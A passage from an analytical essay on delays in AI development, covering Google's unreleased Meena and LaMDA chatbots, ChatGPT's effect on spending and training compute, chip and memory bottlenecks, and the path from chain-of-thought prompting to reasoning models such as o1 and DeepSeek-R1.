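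The evidence about Google Brain points more clearly to low priority. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer who had worked on language models, told Cottier that Google clearly had the resources to build an equivalent of GPT-3 before OpenAI did, but might not have considered it important. PaLM surpassed GPT-3 about 18 months after OpenAI's publication. If Google needed six months to build PaLM, twice as long as OpenAI needed for GPT-3, its recognition lag after GPT-3 was about a year. This estimate relies on a handful of people's recollections and a guess about the build time, so a lag of six or fifteen months would also be consistent with the evidence.

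By 2022 gwern thought both groups had changed their minds. DeepMind had moved fairly quickly and Google Brain somewhat more slowly, even though its head, Jeff Dean, had been enthusiastic about large networks for years. Their bigger problem now was that neither seemed able to turn its models into products, and researchers were leaving for start-ups that could.

### Google's unreleased chatbots

Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at Google's YouTube, began building a language model for conversation as a side project in about 2018. It became Meena, which Google described in a paper in January 2020 but did not release. Google had already used about a third as much compute on Meena as OpenAI used for GPT-3 (see the compute table).

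Google's chatbot researchers also knew that larger models held better conversations. *LaMDA* (2022), the paper on Meena's successor, cites the Meena team's finding of a strong correlation between model size and conversation quality. It is therefore doubtful that Google as a whole lacked the insight about scaling. GPT-3 added evidence that one large model could do many tasks besides conversation.

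Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the Transformer who joined the Meena project, predicted in an internal memo that Meena could replace Google's search engine and earn trillions of dollars, according to International Business Times' *Google Spends $2.7 Billion To Rehire Star AI Engineer*. His prediction remains unproven, but it shows that the people who decided not to release Meena had at least heard an influential engineer's commercial case for it.

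Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening* reports that the team behind Meena asked to release the chatbot, even if only in a limited way, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. Managers refused, saying it did not meet the safety and fairness principles Google had adopted in 2018. Shazeer and De Freitas trained the chatbot on more data with more computing power, and the team renamed it LaMDA. From 2020 the two also tried to get it into Google Assistant, a voice-controlled helper with more than 500 million monthly users. The Assistant team ran experiments with it, but executives would not allow a public demonstration.

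In May 2021 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, presented two recorded conversations in which LaMDA played the dwarf planet Pluto and a paper aeroplane. He asked Shazeer and De Freitas to stay at Google but did not promise to release their chatbot. They left late that year and founded Character Technologies, which opened its chatbots to the public in 2022.

People at Google gave several reasons for the delay:

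- LaMDA sometimes invented facts, such as restaurants that did not exist.
- It might say something offensive. In 2016 Microsoft had withdrawn its chatbot Tay after users provoked it into praising Hitler.
- A public failure could damage Google's reputation and the search advertising that provided most of its parent company's revenue.
- Arguments over AI ethics had made executives more cautious, especially after the departure of Timnit Gebru, a co-author of the paper on stochastic parrots, in late 2020.

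Gaurav Nemade, LaMDA's first product manager, attributed Google's caution mainly to concern about publicity. He told Kantrowitz, in *Why Google Never Shipped Its ChatGPT Predecessor*, that leaders always had public relations in mind, whereas OpenAI would release a product and then work with its users to improve it. Turc gave a more favourable account, saying that ethical concerns were the main reason and that her managers were sincerely worried about misuse. These motives are hard to tell apart from outside, since an offensive chatbot would harm both users and the company's image.

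All of these are reasons for a release lag. An executive can think a chatbot very valuable and still refuse to release it because it might embarrass a company with billions of users. Google's behaviour partly fits this. It kept paying for larger versions of its chatbot and testing them in its products, and it would have had little reason to keep improving the chatbot for two years if it had seen no value in it.

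Dean gave a further explanation to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2025. He said many employees had enjoyed chatting with Meena over lunch during the pandemic, but Google judged chatbots by the standard of a search engine, which should ideally be right every time, and they were not good enough. Dean said the company had not fully appreciated "how useful they could be" for things that people would not ask a search engine to do, such as drafting a letter to a vet or summarising a text.

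This matters because companies weigh a product's benefits against its risks when deciding whether to release it. If Google had valued drafting and summarising more highly, it might have accepted some false answers, or offered a chatbot for writing and left search alone. Google released a chatbot after ChatGPT came out, even though its chatbot still gave false answers, so accuracy had never been an absolute condition. The objections were probably sincere, but they carried more weight because the people who raised them underestimated what users would do with the product. Dean was speaking after the success of chatbots had made this mistake obvious, and as an executive he had reason to describe the delay as careful work. His admission that Google misjudged the usefulness of chatbots is more credible than his defence of the timing, because it is less flattering to the company.

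In May 2022 Google introduced AI Test Kitchen, an app in which LaMDA produced lists of suggestions for reaching a goal. According to EncycloReader, only employees could use it at first, and people in the United States could sign up for early access from August, 31 months after the Meena paper. Blake Lemoine, an engineer whom Google fired after he claimed that LaMDA was sentient, said the company had considered a release at its May conference but decided against it when his claims caused controversy inside Google.

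OpenAI and DeepMind also held work back. Rethink Priorities estimates that OpenAI delayed the GPT-3 paper by four months and DeepMind delayed the Gopher paper by nine, partly because each wanted to postpone wide access to a powerful model. But other laboratories could copy that research, whereas Google, out of caution, kept a working product from users, and the engineers who most wanted to release it left. In 2024 Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion to license Character's technology and bring Shazeer back, about 55 times the estimated cost of all the computing for GPT-3. Less than two years later, in June 2026, he announced that he was leaving for OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026).

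## ChatGPT and the rise in spending, 2022 to 2026

When OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022, Google and DeepMind already had capable chatbots, LaMDA and Sparrow. Like ChatGPT, Sparrow had learned from people's judgments of its answers, as The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* noted at the time. OpenAI had been selling access to much the same model for most of the year. The release therefore comes close to an experiment in which only recognition changed. If sudden recognition causes a jump in training compute, compute should have risen above its old trend soon afterwards.

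### What ChatGPT added

A language model that has learned only to predict text does not reliably do what a user asks. If somebody types a request for five birthday ideas, it may continue with a second request, because lists of requests also occur online. Instruction tuning is further training that teaches a model to carry out the request instead. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI did this to GPT-3 with the help of about 40 contractors:

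1. The contractors wrote good answers to requests, and GPT-3 trained on them. This step used about 13,000 requests, some from OpenAI's customers and some that the contractors had made up.
2. The contractors ranked several answers from the model to each of about 33,000 requests. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict which answer they would prefer.
3. The first model answered about 31,000 requests from customers. The reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning adjusted the first model's weights towards answers with high scores.

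OpenAI called the result InstructGPT. The contractors preferred its answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given examples of the task. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should use only text the user supplied, 21% of InstructGPT's answers contained invented content, compared with 41% of GPT-3's. People who had produced none of the training data had about the same preferences as those who had.

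But scores on several standard tests fell, and OpenAI mixed ordinary text prediction into the last training step to limit the drop. Instruction tuning had mostly made GPT-3's existing abilities easier to reach. This fits nost's earlier complaint that poor results from GPT-3 often showed only that it had misread the task.

OpenAI (2022) trained ChatGPT with the same methods and added conversations in which its trainers wrote both sides. The company started from a GPT-3.5 model that had finished training early in 2022. Earlier models had been available mainly through an interface for programmers, but anyone could use ChatGPT on a free web page.

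Four of the people who built ChatGPT spoke to MIT Technology Review three months after its release (Heaven, 2023, *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*). John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that standard tests showed little difference in ability between ChatGPT and the earlier models. Jan Leike, who led the team that had developed the tuning method, said that ChatGPT was "not a fundamentally more capable model". Developers seldom play down a successful product, so these statements are fairly good evidence. Liam Fedus, another of the four, said that adding conversations to the training data had helped a great deal, so the web page was not the only improvement.

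OpenAI could probably have built a weaker ChatGPT well before 2022. Researchers had used human preferences to train programs to play simple games by 2017 and to improve summaries by 2020, and GPT-3 existed by May 2020. Paying contractors for human feedback cost little compared with GPT-3. If a useful chatbot became feasible between late 2020 and mid-2021, OpenAI took one and a half to two years to release one. It spent part of that time developing and testing InstructGPT, and an earlier chatbot would have made more mistakes.

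Even ChatGPT's developers had not recognised how many people would want it. OpenAI regarded it as a research preview for collecting feedback, and Leike admitted that the team did not understand why it had spread so fast. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy, thought that after years of working with such models, the team had forgotten how surprising they could be to outsiders.

### Users and Google's "code red"

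ChatGPT had 100 million users by January 2023, according to *ChatGPT (Nov 2022)*, an anonymous technical summary. In November 2025, OpenAI reported about 800 million weekly users.

These numbers were public evidence of demand, which test scores could not provide. Microsoft had needed private sales figures to learn something similar. An investor who read the GPT-3 paper had to guess whether anybody would use such a model, and the programmers who had access to it were too few and too unusual to show whether other people would. ChatGPT also let investors try the model themselves in a few minutes, for free.

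Google reacted within about three weeks. In December 2022 the New York Times reported that managers saw ChatGPT as a "code red" for the search business, according to SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI's chatbot* (2022). Sundar Pichai changed existing plans in order to speed up work on AI and held several meetings about AI with Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, according to ETCentric's *Google Taps Page and Brin to Take on ChatGPT for AI Search*. Pichai later said he had not used the phrase "code red" himself, but did not deny that somebody had, according to Fortune (2023).

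Google had known for almost three years what its own chatbot could do, but it learned from ChatGPT that a competitor could release a chatbot with known faults and gain users rather than lose its reputation. Yann LeCun said at the time that a start-up could take risks that more established companies avoided, according to Popular Science. ChatGPT had made it less risky to release a chatbot and more risky to withhold one. By April 2023 Samsung was reportedly considering replacing Google with Microsoft's Bing as the default search engine on its phones, which put a $3 billion-a-year contract in doubt.

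Three years later, the roles had reversed. Goldman (2025) reports in *Sam Altman declares 'Code Red' as Google's Gemini surges* that Altman declared a code red at OpenAI in December 2025 because of progress by Google's Gemini models. Google had lost first place in chatbots by releasing late, but it had the chips, data and staff to catch up once it decided to.

### When each kind of spending turned upwards

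Capital spending is what companies pay for assets that last for years, such as data centres and the chips inside them. The table shows the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and Meta alongside private investment in AI companies, which includes venture capital. All amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Year | Event | Capital spending of the four companies | Private investment in all AI | Private investment in generative AI |
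|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 (May) | 94 | 74 | – |
| 2021 | | – | 145 | – |
| 2022 | ChatGPT (November) | 162 (with Oracle) | 113 | about 4 |
| 2023 | | about 160 (with Oracle) | 104 | 29 |
| 2024 | | 251 | 151 | 34 |
| 2025 | | 416 | 345 | 171 |
| 2026 | | up to 740 (planned) | – | – |

The capital spending figures for 2020 and 2022 come from Voronoi, a site that publishes charts, and the 2022 figure includes the software company Oracle. The totals for 2024 and 2025 come from Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective* and include equipment acquired through finance leases, which work much like buying on credit. Without the leased equipment, the 2024 total would be about $224 billion. Some of the money had nothing to do with AI, especially at Amazon, which also builds warehouses. These differences are too small to explain a rise from $94 billion to $416 billion, but they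 make comparisons between neighbouring years less certain.

Stanford HAI, an institute at Stanford University, is the source of the investment figures. Its *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the figures for all AI and the last figure for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. The earlier generative figures follow from its *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025). The 2026 edition puts growth in generative AI investment in 2025 at over 200%, which suggests that Stanford has since raised its estimate for 2024 to about $55 billion. The apparent fivefold rise in 2025 was therefore probably closer to threefold.

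Investment in generative AI was the first kind of spending to accelerate. It less than tripled between 2019 and 2022, according to an older version of the same data that Voronoi reproduces, even though GPT-3 came out during those years. It then grew about sevenfold in 2023. Some of that growth came from Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI, which was under negotiation before ChatGPT's release. If the 2023 figure includes the whole sum, other investment still grew more than fourfold. Investors thus responded within months of ChatGPT's release, but almost three years after GPT-3's.

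Investors at first funded generative AI by cutting back elsewhere. Private investment in AI as a whole fell in 2023, and the part that did not go to generative AI fell from about $109 billion to about $76 billion. Total investment did not rise again until 2024, so using the total alone would date the rise in generative AI investment a year too late. The 2021 peak in total investment could also mislead, since generative AI received only a small part of that money.

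Capital spending began to rise later in 2023. Epoch AI analyzed company filings and found that spending by the four companies and Oracle grew by 72% a year from the second quarter of 2023. They spent $141 billion in the last quarter of 2025. Given 72% annual growth, they would have spent about $36 billion in the second quarter of 2023, less than the 2022 average of about $40 billion a quarter. The same calculation produced the table's estimate for 2023. Half a year after ChatGPT's release, therefore, the largest companies were spending no more than before. Payments follow orders, so their executives may have decided to spend more some months before spending rose.

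A lack of money does not explain why companies held back earlier. In 2021 the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, held 3.3 times as much cash as they spent on capital investment that year, according to S&P Global (2026). This ratio was a record and three times the level at the height of the internet boom around 2000. The four companies and Oracle accounted for 13% of the index's capital spending in 2020 and 30% in 2025.

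Planned spending for 2026 kept growing during the year. Early in 2026, Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft expected to spend a combined $495 billion, 61% more than in 2025, according to S&P Global. By October, the same three companies planned to spend as much as $595 billion and Meta as much as $145 billion, according to figures in Fortune.

### What slowed the response

More money could not quickly produce more computing, partly because AI chips are hard to make. Each one combines processors with stacks of very fast memory, and a factory has to join them closely enough for data to move between them at high speed. This step, called advanced packaging, depends mostly on one Taiwanese company, TSMC.

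Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes the processors about 16 weeks before a finished chip ships and packages them about 8 weeks before. An order for chips would therefore take about four months even if every stage had spare capacity, which was not the case. TSMC could package about 13,000 to 16,000 wafers (the silicon discs that hold many chips) a month at the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 a year later, and 65,000 to 75,000 by the end of 2025. Packaging capacity grew almost fivefold in those two years, but it was still the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025.

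Memory then became the tightest constraint, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). In the second half of 2025, the four leading American designers of AI chips bought nearly all the supply, even though US export controls had largely shut out Chinese buyers. Some customers reportedly offered to pay for a memory manufacturer's new production lines. Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027, five years after ChatGPT's release.

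Processors were less of a problem because their factories also serve makers of phones and personal computers. AI chips took only about 12% of the most advanced production in 2025, so their designers could outbid other customers instead of waiting for new factories. But AI chips already used more than 90% of the supply of packaging and memory, which left almost no capacity to take from other customers.

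The table compares these delays with those that follow the chips.

| Step | Delay |
|---|---|
| Making and packaging a chip | About 4 months, if capacity is free |
| Waiting for more packaging capacity | Capacity grew 2.6-fold in 2024 and 1.9-fold in 2025 |
| Building a one-gigawatt data centre | About 2 years |
| Starting a very large cloud contract | At least 15 months for OpenAI's contract with Oracle |
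| Training a leading model | Weeks to months, and probably never much more than a year |

In September 2025 OpenAI signed a five-year, $300 billion contract with Oracle that begins in 2027. The data centres will need 4.5 gigawatts of power. Technology companies now had to secure electricity themselves. In December 2025 Alphabet agreed to buy Intersect, an energy developer, for $4.75 billion and take on its debts, to speed up the development of Alphabet's data centres.

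These delays overlap, because a company can order chips while it puts up the building. Construction usually takes the longest. A company that decided in January 2023 to build a one-gigawatt data centre could have opened it in early 2025 and finished a nine-month training run there late that year. It could have trained sooner by putting chips in existing buildings, as most companies did at first, but only at a smaller scale.

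The length of training runs also limits growth in training compute. Developers have been making runs about 1.4 times as long each year, which accounts for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. This trend cannot continue for long, because a model that trained for much more than a year would be using outdated chips and methods by the time it was ready. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, training compute would grow about threefold a year instead of nearly fivefold. Companies would have to spend even more on chips to keep the old pace.

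### Whether training compute jumped

Despite the change in spending, training compute grew at about the same rate after ChatGPT as before. Epoch AI found that the compute used to train notable models grew 4.1-fold a year from 2010 to May 2024. From February 2022, the rate was 4.4-fold a year, but the data for that period are consistent with anything from 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold.

The researchers also tested whether the trend had changed by comparing steady exponential growth with a single acceleration, a sudden break and a rate that keeps rising. They repeated the comparison on many random resamples of the models to see whether the result depended on a few of them. The single acceleration fitted better than steady growth in 42% of the resamples, and the sudden break did in 46%, so neither was convincing. In both cases the best estimate for the date of the change was December 2018, with a range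 of about ten years. Epoch AI concluded that it could not rule out an acceleration.

One result does point to ChatGPT. When the researchers looked only at language models and allowed for a sudden break in the trend, the best-fitting date for the break was November 2022, the month ChatGPT was released. But a steady trend fit better in 65% of the resamples, and the break could have come anywhere from January 2018 to November 2023. The match with ChatGPT's release is probably a coincidence, because a language model that appeared within weeks of ChatGPT could not have owed its size to money that ChatGPT attracted.

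A simpler test is to calculate how large later models would have been if compute had grown four- or fivefold a year from GPT-3. Epoch AI did this for GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. The last row extends the calculation to Grok 4, the largest known training run as of mid-2026.

| Model | Made public | Expected at 4-fold growth (FLOP) | Expected at 5-fold growth (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
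| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | 4 × 10²⁵ | 8 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 4 × 10²⁶ | 1 × 10²⁷ | 5 × 10²⁶ |

All three fall between the two lines. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 before it released ChatGPT, so GPT-4 predates the new investment. The training compute of the largest models grew about 4.5-fold a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and about 3.9-fold a year from GPT-4 to Grok 4. This is fairly strong evidence against a jump in growth, at least until the middle of 2025, but there are too few models, and the estimates for each are too rough, for it to be evidence of a slowdown.

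Developers often keep their training compute secret, so someone may have trained a larger model than Grok 4. The test may also have come too early. Capital spending began to rise in mid-2023 and construction takes about two years, so the largest new data centres could hardly have contributed to models before 2025. If the spending of 2025 and 2026 raises the growth rate, the effect should appear in models from 2026 onwards.

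Training compute grew unusually fast before GPT-3. Epoch AI estimates that growth for the ten largest language models at any time slowed to about fivefold a year around mid-2020. A single trend fitted to data from June 2017 to May 2024 gives about tenfold a year, so growth before the slowdown must have been even faster. Language models started small compared with other AI systems, and developers could enlarge them quickly with chips they already had or could easily buy. Epoch AI suggests that something similar happened across AI between 2010 and 2018, when experiments used much less compute than was available. Once training runs exceeded about 10²² operations, developers needed large, purpose-built clusters, and growth slowed. Epoch AI is not confident in this explanation, but it fits the timing for language models. Developers had used much of the spare capacity in existing chips by 2020,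 two years before most investors noticed the technology.

ChatGPT therefore could not release a large stock of idle computing. It brought in money to build more, which was needed to maintain the earlier growth rate. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Starting from the $12 million that Cottier had estimated for GPT-3's final run, five years of growth at that rate would bring the cost to almost $1 billion. Only a company with large revenue or very willing investors could pay for several such runs and the experiments that precede each one.

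Without ChatGPT, growth in training compute would probably have slowed between 2023 and 2025. No one can say by how much, because Microsoft had decided to pay for OpenAI's next models anyway, and Google could have matched it from its own profits. ChatGPT seems to have affected training mainly by sustaining existing growth in compute when it was about to become too expensive for most of the developers involved.

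### Training models and serving users

The rise in capital spending was much steeper than its effect on training because a large share of the new chips is used for inference, which means running a finished model to answer users' requests. Each answer takes very little computing compared with training, but hundreds of millions of people ask for answers every week.

Stanford HAI's 2026 edition breaks down what two developers spent on computing, using data from Epoch AI. The amounts are in billions of dollars.

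| Developer and year | Research and training | Serving users | Share for serving users |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 4.0 | 1.8 | 31% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 8.3 | 8.0 | 49% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 4.1 | 2.7 | 40% |

OpenAI's spending on research and training doubled in a year, while its spending on serving users more than quadrupled. The research and training figures include experiments, so they overstate spending on finished models.

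The two companies spent about $12 billion on computing for research and training in 2025, when the four largest investors' capital spending was $416 billion. The two sums are not directly comparable, because developers mostly rent their computing and data centre owners recover their costs over several years. Google and Meta also train large models on their own chips. Even so, the gap is so wide that growth in capital spending is a poor measure of growth in training.

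Serving users takes chips that could otherwise train larger models, and in early 2026 demand for AI computing still exceeded supply at Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft. But revenue from customers also helps to justify building more data centres. A developer that had kept its models private could have used all its chips for training, though it would have had much more trouble raising the money to buy them.

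## The delay between reasoning prompts and reasoning models, 2022 to 2025

Training language models to reason step by step before answering led to one of their largest improvements after ChatGPT, and it needed little extra money. In January 2022, Google researchers reported that models solved many more problems if they first wrote out intermediate steps. OpenAI released o1, the first major model trained to reason this way, 32 months later, in September 2024. Any avoidable delay was in developing the training method, so this case helps test whether laboratories that already had money and chips still overlooked something.

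### Worked examples in the prompt

Chain-of-thought prompting means showing a model some worked solutions before asking it a new question. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) give the example of a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. A model that had seen a similar problem with only its final answer answered 27. When the example included the working, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and correctly answered 9.

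Writing out steps lets a model do more computation on a hard problem, since it does a roughly fixed amount for each token. But the extra computation alone does not explain the gain. When Wei and colleagues had models write a row of dots before the answer, scores hardly changed. Asking for the reasoning after the answer did not help either. They also read 50 solutions in which Google's LaMDA had reached the right answer and found sound reasoning in 48.

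A few months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, got much of the same benefit without any examples. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write, and then asked it for the final answer. The table shows scores on GSM8K, a set of school word problems that take two to eight steps.

| Model | What the prompt contained | Problems solved |
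|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | The question only | 10.4% |
| InstructGPT | Eight examples with answers only | 15.6% |
| InstructGPT | "Let's think step by step" | 40.7% |
| InstructGPT | Eight worked examples | 48.7% |
| PaLM | Examples with answers only | 17.9% |
| PaLM | Worked examples | 56.9% |
| PaLM | Worked examples, taking the most common of many answers | 74.4% |

The prompts did not change the models' weights, so the models already had the ability. Kojima and colleagues called such abilities "untapped and understudied". The last row also shows that by 2022 researchers could get better answers by using more computing power when they ran a model.

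The step-by-step sentence did not improve scores on commonsense questions. Wei and colleagues found gains only in models of around 100 billion parameters; smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps. Few organisations had a model that large in January 2022.

### Training on answers that a program can check

The next step was to train models to reason well instead of asking them to. Researchers had trained models on worked solutions since at least 2017, but people had to write the solutions, which was expensive. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, published a way around this in March 2022:

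1. Show the model about ten worked examples and have it write solutions to thousands of questions whose answers are known.
2. Keep the solutions that end in the right answer.
3. Where the model failed, give it the right answer as a hint and have it try again. Keep the successful solutions but remove the hint.
4. Train the original model on everything kept, then repeat the process with the improved model.

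Zelikman and colleagues used a model with 6 billion parameters, which scored 72.5% on a test of common-sense questions. A model 30 times larger that had trained to answer directly scored 73.0%. The researchers noted that their filter approximates reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and they recommended further study of the connection.

The clearest public account of the full-scale version is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its researchers started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a large model that had learned to predict text, and trained it into an experimental model called R1-Zero. For each question the model wrote 16 solutions. A program checked the final answers, or ran the code if the task was to write a program, and gave each solution a reward. The training algorithm then compared each solution with the others in its group:

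advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If 4 of the 16 solutions are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right solution gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the right solutions more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Unlike STaR, which discarded wrong solutions, this method also learns from them. The example leaves out R1-Zero's equally weighted reward for using the required format.

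DeepSeek's researchers trained R1-Zero without showing it how to reason. During training, its solutions grew to thousands of tokens, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. It also mixed English and Chinese in a single solution. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek added several thousand readable examples and further training on ordinary tasks.

OpenAI disclosed much less about o1. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) says only that reinforcement learning taught the model to use a long chain of thought, and that scores rose steadily with more training and more time to reason. The table gives results on the 2024 AIME, a contest for strong American school pupils in which every answer is a whole number.

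| Model | One attempt | Most common of several answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier general model | 9.3% | 13.4% (64 attempts) |
| o1-preview, the first version released | 44.6% | 56.7% (64 attempts) |
| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% (64 attempts) |
| R1-Zero at the start of reinforcement learning | 15.6% | – |
| R1-Zero after training | 77.9% | 86.7% (16 attempts) |

OpenAI gives GPT-4o's score as 12% elsewhere in the same announcement, which makes little difference. DeepSeek's comparison is better evidence because both of its rows describe the same model, before and after the training. OpenAI has not said which model it started from, so some of o1's lead over GPT-4o may have come from other changes. GPT-4o gained only four points from 64 attempts, so extra computing at the time of use helped little on hard problems without the training.

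### What was missing in 2022

The case for neglect is that the main parts of the method were public by March 2022 and the training was cheap. DeepSeek later put the cost of R1's reasoning training at about $294,000, compared with $5.6 million for the final training run of the base model. Training a model of PaLM's design this way would have cost more, because it used all 540 billion parameters for every token, about 15 times as many as DeepSeek's model uses. If the computing that chips provided per dollar also grew 1.5 times a year, the same training would have cost roughly $15 million in early 2022. This estimate excludes failed experiments and could easily be several times too low, but Google could have afforded it.

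The first evidence that ingredients were missing is the length of the solutions. GPT-3 could handle only 2,048 tokens. R1-Zero could write up to 32,768 tokens for most of its training and 65,536 at the end, and its scores rose sharply when DeepSeek raised the limit. A model with GPT-3's design would have run out of room long before finishing a solution of that length. By March 2023, OpenAI had a version of GPT-4 that could handle about 32,000 tokens.

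The starting model also had to be good enough to solve some of the questions already. If all 16 solutions to a question are wrong, none earns the reward for a right answer and the model learns nothing about how to solve it. A model with a 15.6% chance of success on each attempt will produce at least one right solution 93% of the time, compared with less than 2% of the time for a model with a 0.1% chance. Zelikman and colleagues found that GPT-2 was too weak to start their process even on arithmetic.

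This problem was less serious for the largest models of 2022. PaLM could already solve more than half of the school problems, so Google could have started with those and moved on to harder ones. Nobody published a full-scale version of that experiment, so it is unclear how far the skill would have carried over to contest mathematics. A model much better at school mathematics was probably feasible in 2022, but one like o1 probably needed a base closer to GPT-4, which finished training in August 2022.

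The idea behind o1 was familiar. Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, an interview, calls the combination of language models with the kind of learning behind AlphaGo a "holy grail" for many leading laboratories. AlphaGo was the DeepMind program that beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016. Van Doorn, Topaz and Rute (2024) discussed o1 on launch day in a forum thread on computer-checked proofs, *OpenAI "Learning to Reason with LLMs"*. Rute observed that the approach closely resembled methods that already worked in that field. Laboratories therefore knew the goal but lacked evidence that a particular recipe would reach it with ordinary language.

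OpenAI seems to have found that evidence in 2023. According to TechCrunch reporting relayed by the news site cnyes, its researchers made a breakthrough that year by combining language models, reinforcement learning and extra computing when the model is used. OpenAI then quickly set up a team to develop the result. Its list of foundational contributors to o1 includes Jason Wei, first author on the chain-of-thought paper, and Ilya Sutskever of the AlexNet team.

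Depending on when in 2023 the breakthrough came, OpenAI committed a team roughly 5 to 16 months after GPT-4 finished training, or 10 to 21 months after the STaR paper. Building, testing and releasing o1 took another 9 to 20 months. Some of the time before OpenAI committed the team went into research that had to succeed before anyone could sensibly fund a large project, so the recognition lag was probably under a year and may have been close to zero.

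Competitors needed much less time once o1 existed. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Google had a reasoning model by that month, and Anthropic followed in February, four to six months after o1-preview. By comparison, Google had needed about 18 months to surpass GPT-3. Some of these projects had probably begun before o1 came out, and training an existing model to reason is a smaller job than building a new one. But o1 also showed that the method worked, which had been the main doubt.

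### Whether progress jumped

The change from ordinary to reasoning models produced a small jump in capability, followed by faster progress. Epoch AI fits one line to the record-setting ordinary models on its capabilities index and another to the record-setting reasoning models. On 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini, the reasoning line was at 137.3 and the ordinary line at about 132.6. The 4.7-point gap equals about nine months of progress at the ordinary models' rate of 6.4 points a year.

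That rate includes models released after o1, some of which may have benefited from reasoning research. The jump is larger when measured against only the earlier records. The best score rose from 126.2 in March 2023 to 130.0 in June 2024, or 3 points a year, and o1-mini's score of 136.6 was about two years ahead of that trend. This figure is rough because GPT-4's score at the start of the period is uncertain by several points, but both estimates are far below the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a substantial discontinuity.

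DeepSeek's models provide a check, because R1 started from V3's base model. V3 scored 133.1, and R1 scored 139.7 less than a month later. Their 90% intervals do not overlap. The 6.6-point gain from reasoning training and the other changes DeepSeek made to R1 equals about a year of progress at the old rate.

The slope changed too, but estimates of when and by how much depend on the method.

| Measure | Earlier or longer-run rate | Faster rate | Uncertainty |
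|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's index, one line with a bend | 8.3 points a year | 15.5 points a year from April 2024 | Speed-up of 1.3 to 3.1 times; bend between March 2023 and August 2024 |
| Epoch's index, separate lines | 6 points a year for ordinary models | 14 points a year for reasoning models | Few records: 10 ordinary and 13 reasoning models |
| METR's task length | Doubling every 196 days since 2019 | Doubling every 131 days since 2023 | 107 to 161 days for the faster rate |
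| METR's task length | As above | Doubling every 89 days since 2024 | No interval published |

The bend in the first row comes five months before o1, and even the latest plausible date is a few weeks before it. This timing is weaker evidence against reasoning models as the cause than it looks, because Epoch AI required the two parts of the line to meet, so a sudden step in September would have pulled the bend to an earlier date. The bent line beat a straight one in 80% or 90% of resamples of the data, depending on how heavily the test penalised extra complexity.

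Unlike the other rows, the last two measure the length of task that a model completes half the time, as estimated in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures length by how long a human expert needs, mostly for programming tasks. Doubling every 196 days means growth of about 3.6-fold a year, and doubling every 131 days means about 6.9-fold.

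These rates depend on the choice of tasks, and the shortest doubling time, 89 days, is the least certain. When METR (2026) revised its set of tasks, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, partly because the estimates for old versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57%. Individual estimates are also imprecise. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's task length at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from under 2 hours to more than 20.

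Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves on four measures of AI capability. Three of the measures had clearly accelerated, and across those three, separate lines for ordinary and reasoning models predicted later results best. The fourth, based on machine-learning tasks in which a model gets five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three that accelerated focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers, so progress on work that is harder to check may have sped up less.

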